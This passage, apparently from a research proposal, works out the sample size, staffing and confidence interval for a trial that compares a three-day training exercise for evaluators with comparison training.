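Under the earlier assumptions, detecting an effect of *d* = 0.5 requires about 24 teams per group, or about 15 if the researchers adjust for scores on a similar task done before training. With that adjustment, the two groups would need about 30 teams, or 150 people, in total. Existing evaluator organisations are probably too small to supply that many people, so most participants would have to be security testers, auditors and graduate students who want to enter the field. The result might not apply to experienced evaluators,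 who could take part in a smaller follow-up.

With four teams in each run, the exercise group needs four runs. Each run takes seven staff three days, so the four take 84 days of staff time, not counting the comparison training. The researchers should publish in advance what they would count as success. If the two groups scored equally well, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them would run from about −0.35 to 0.35. That would rule out the moderate benefit the trial is designed to detect, but not a small one, and organisers would have good reason to spend the three days on practice with real models instead.
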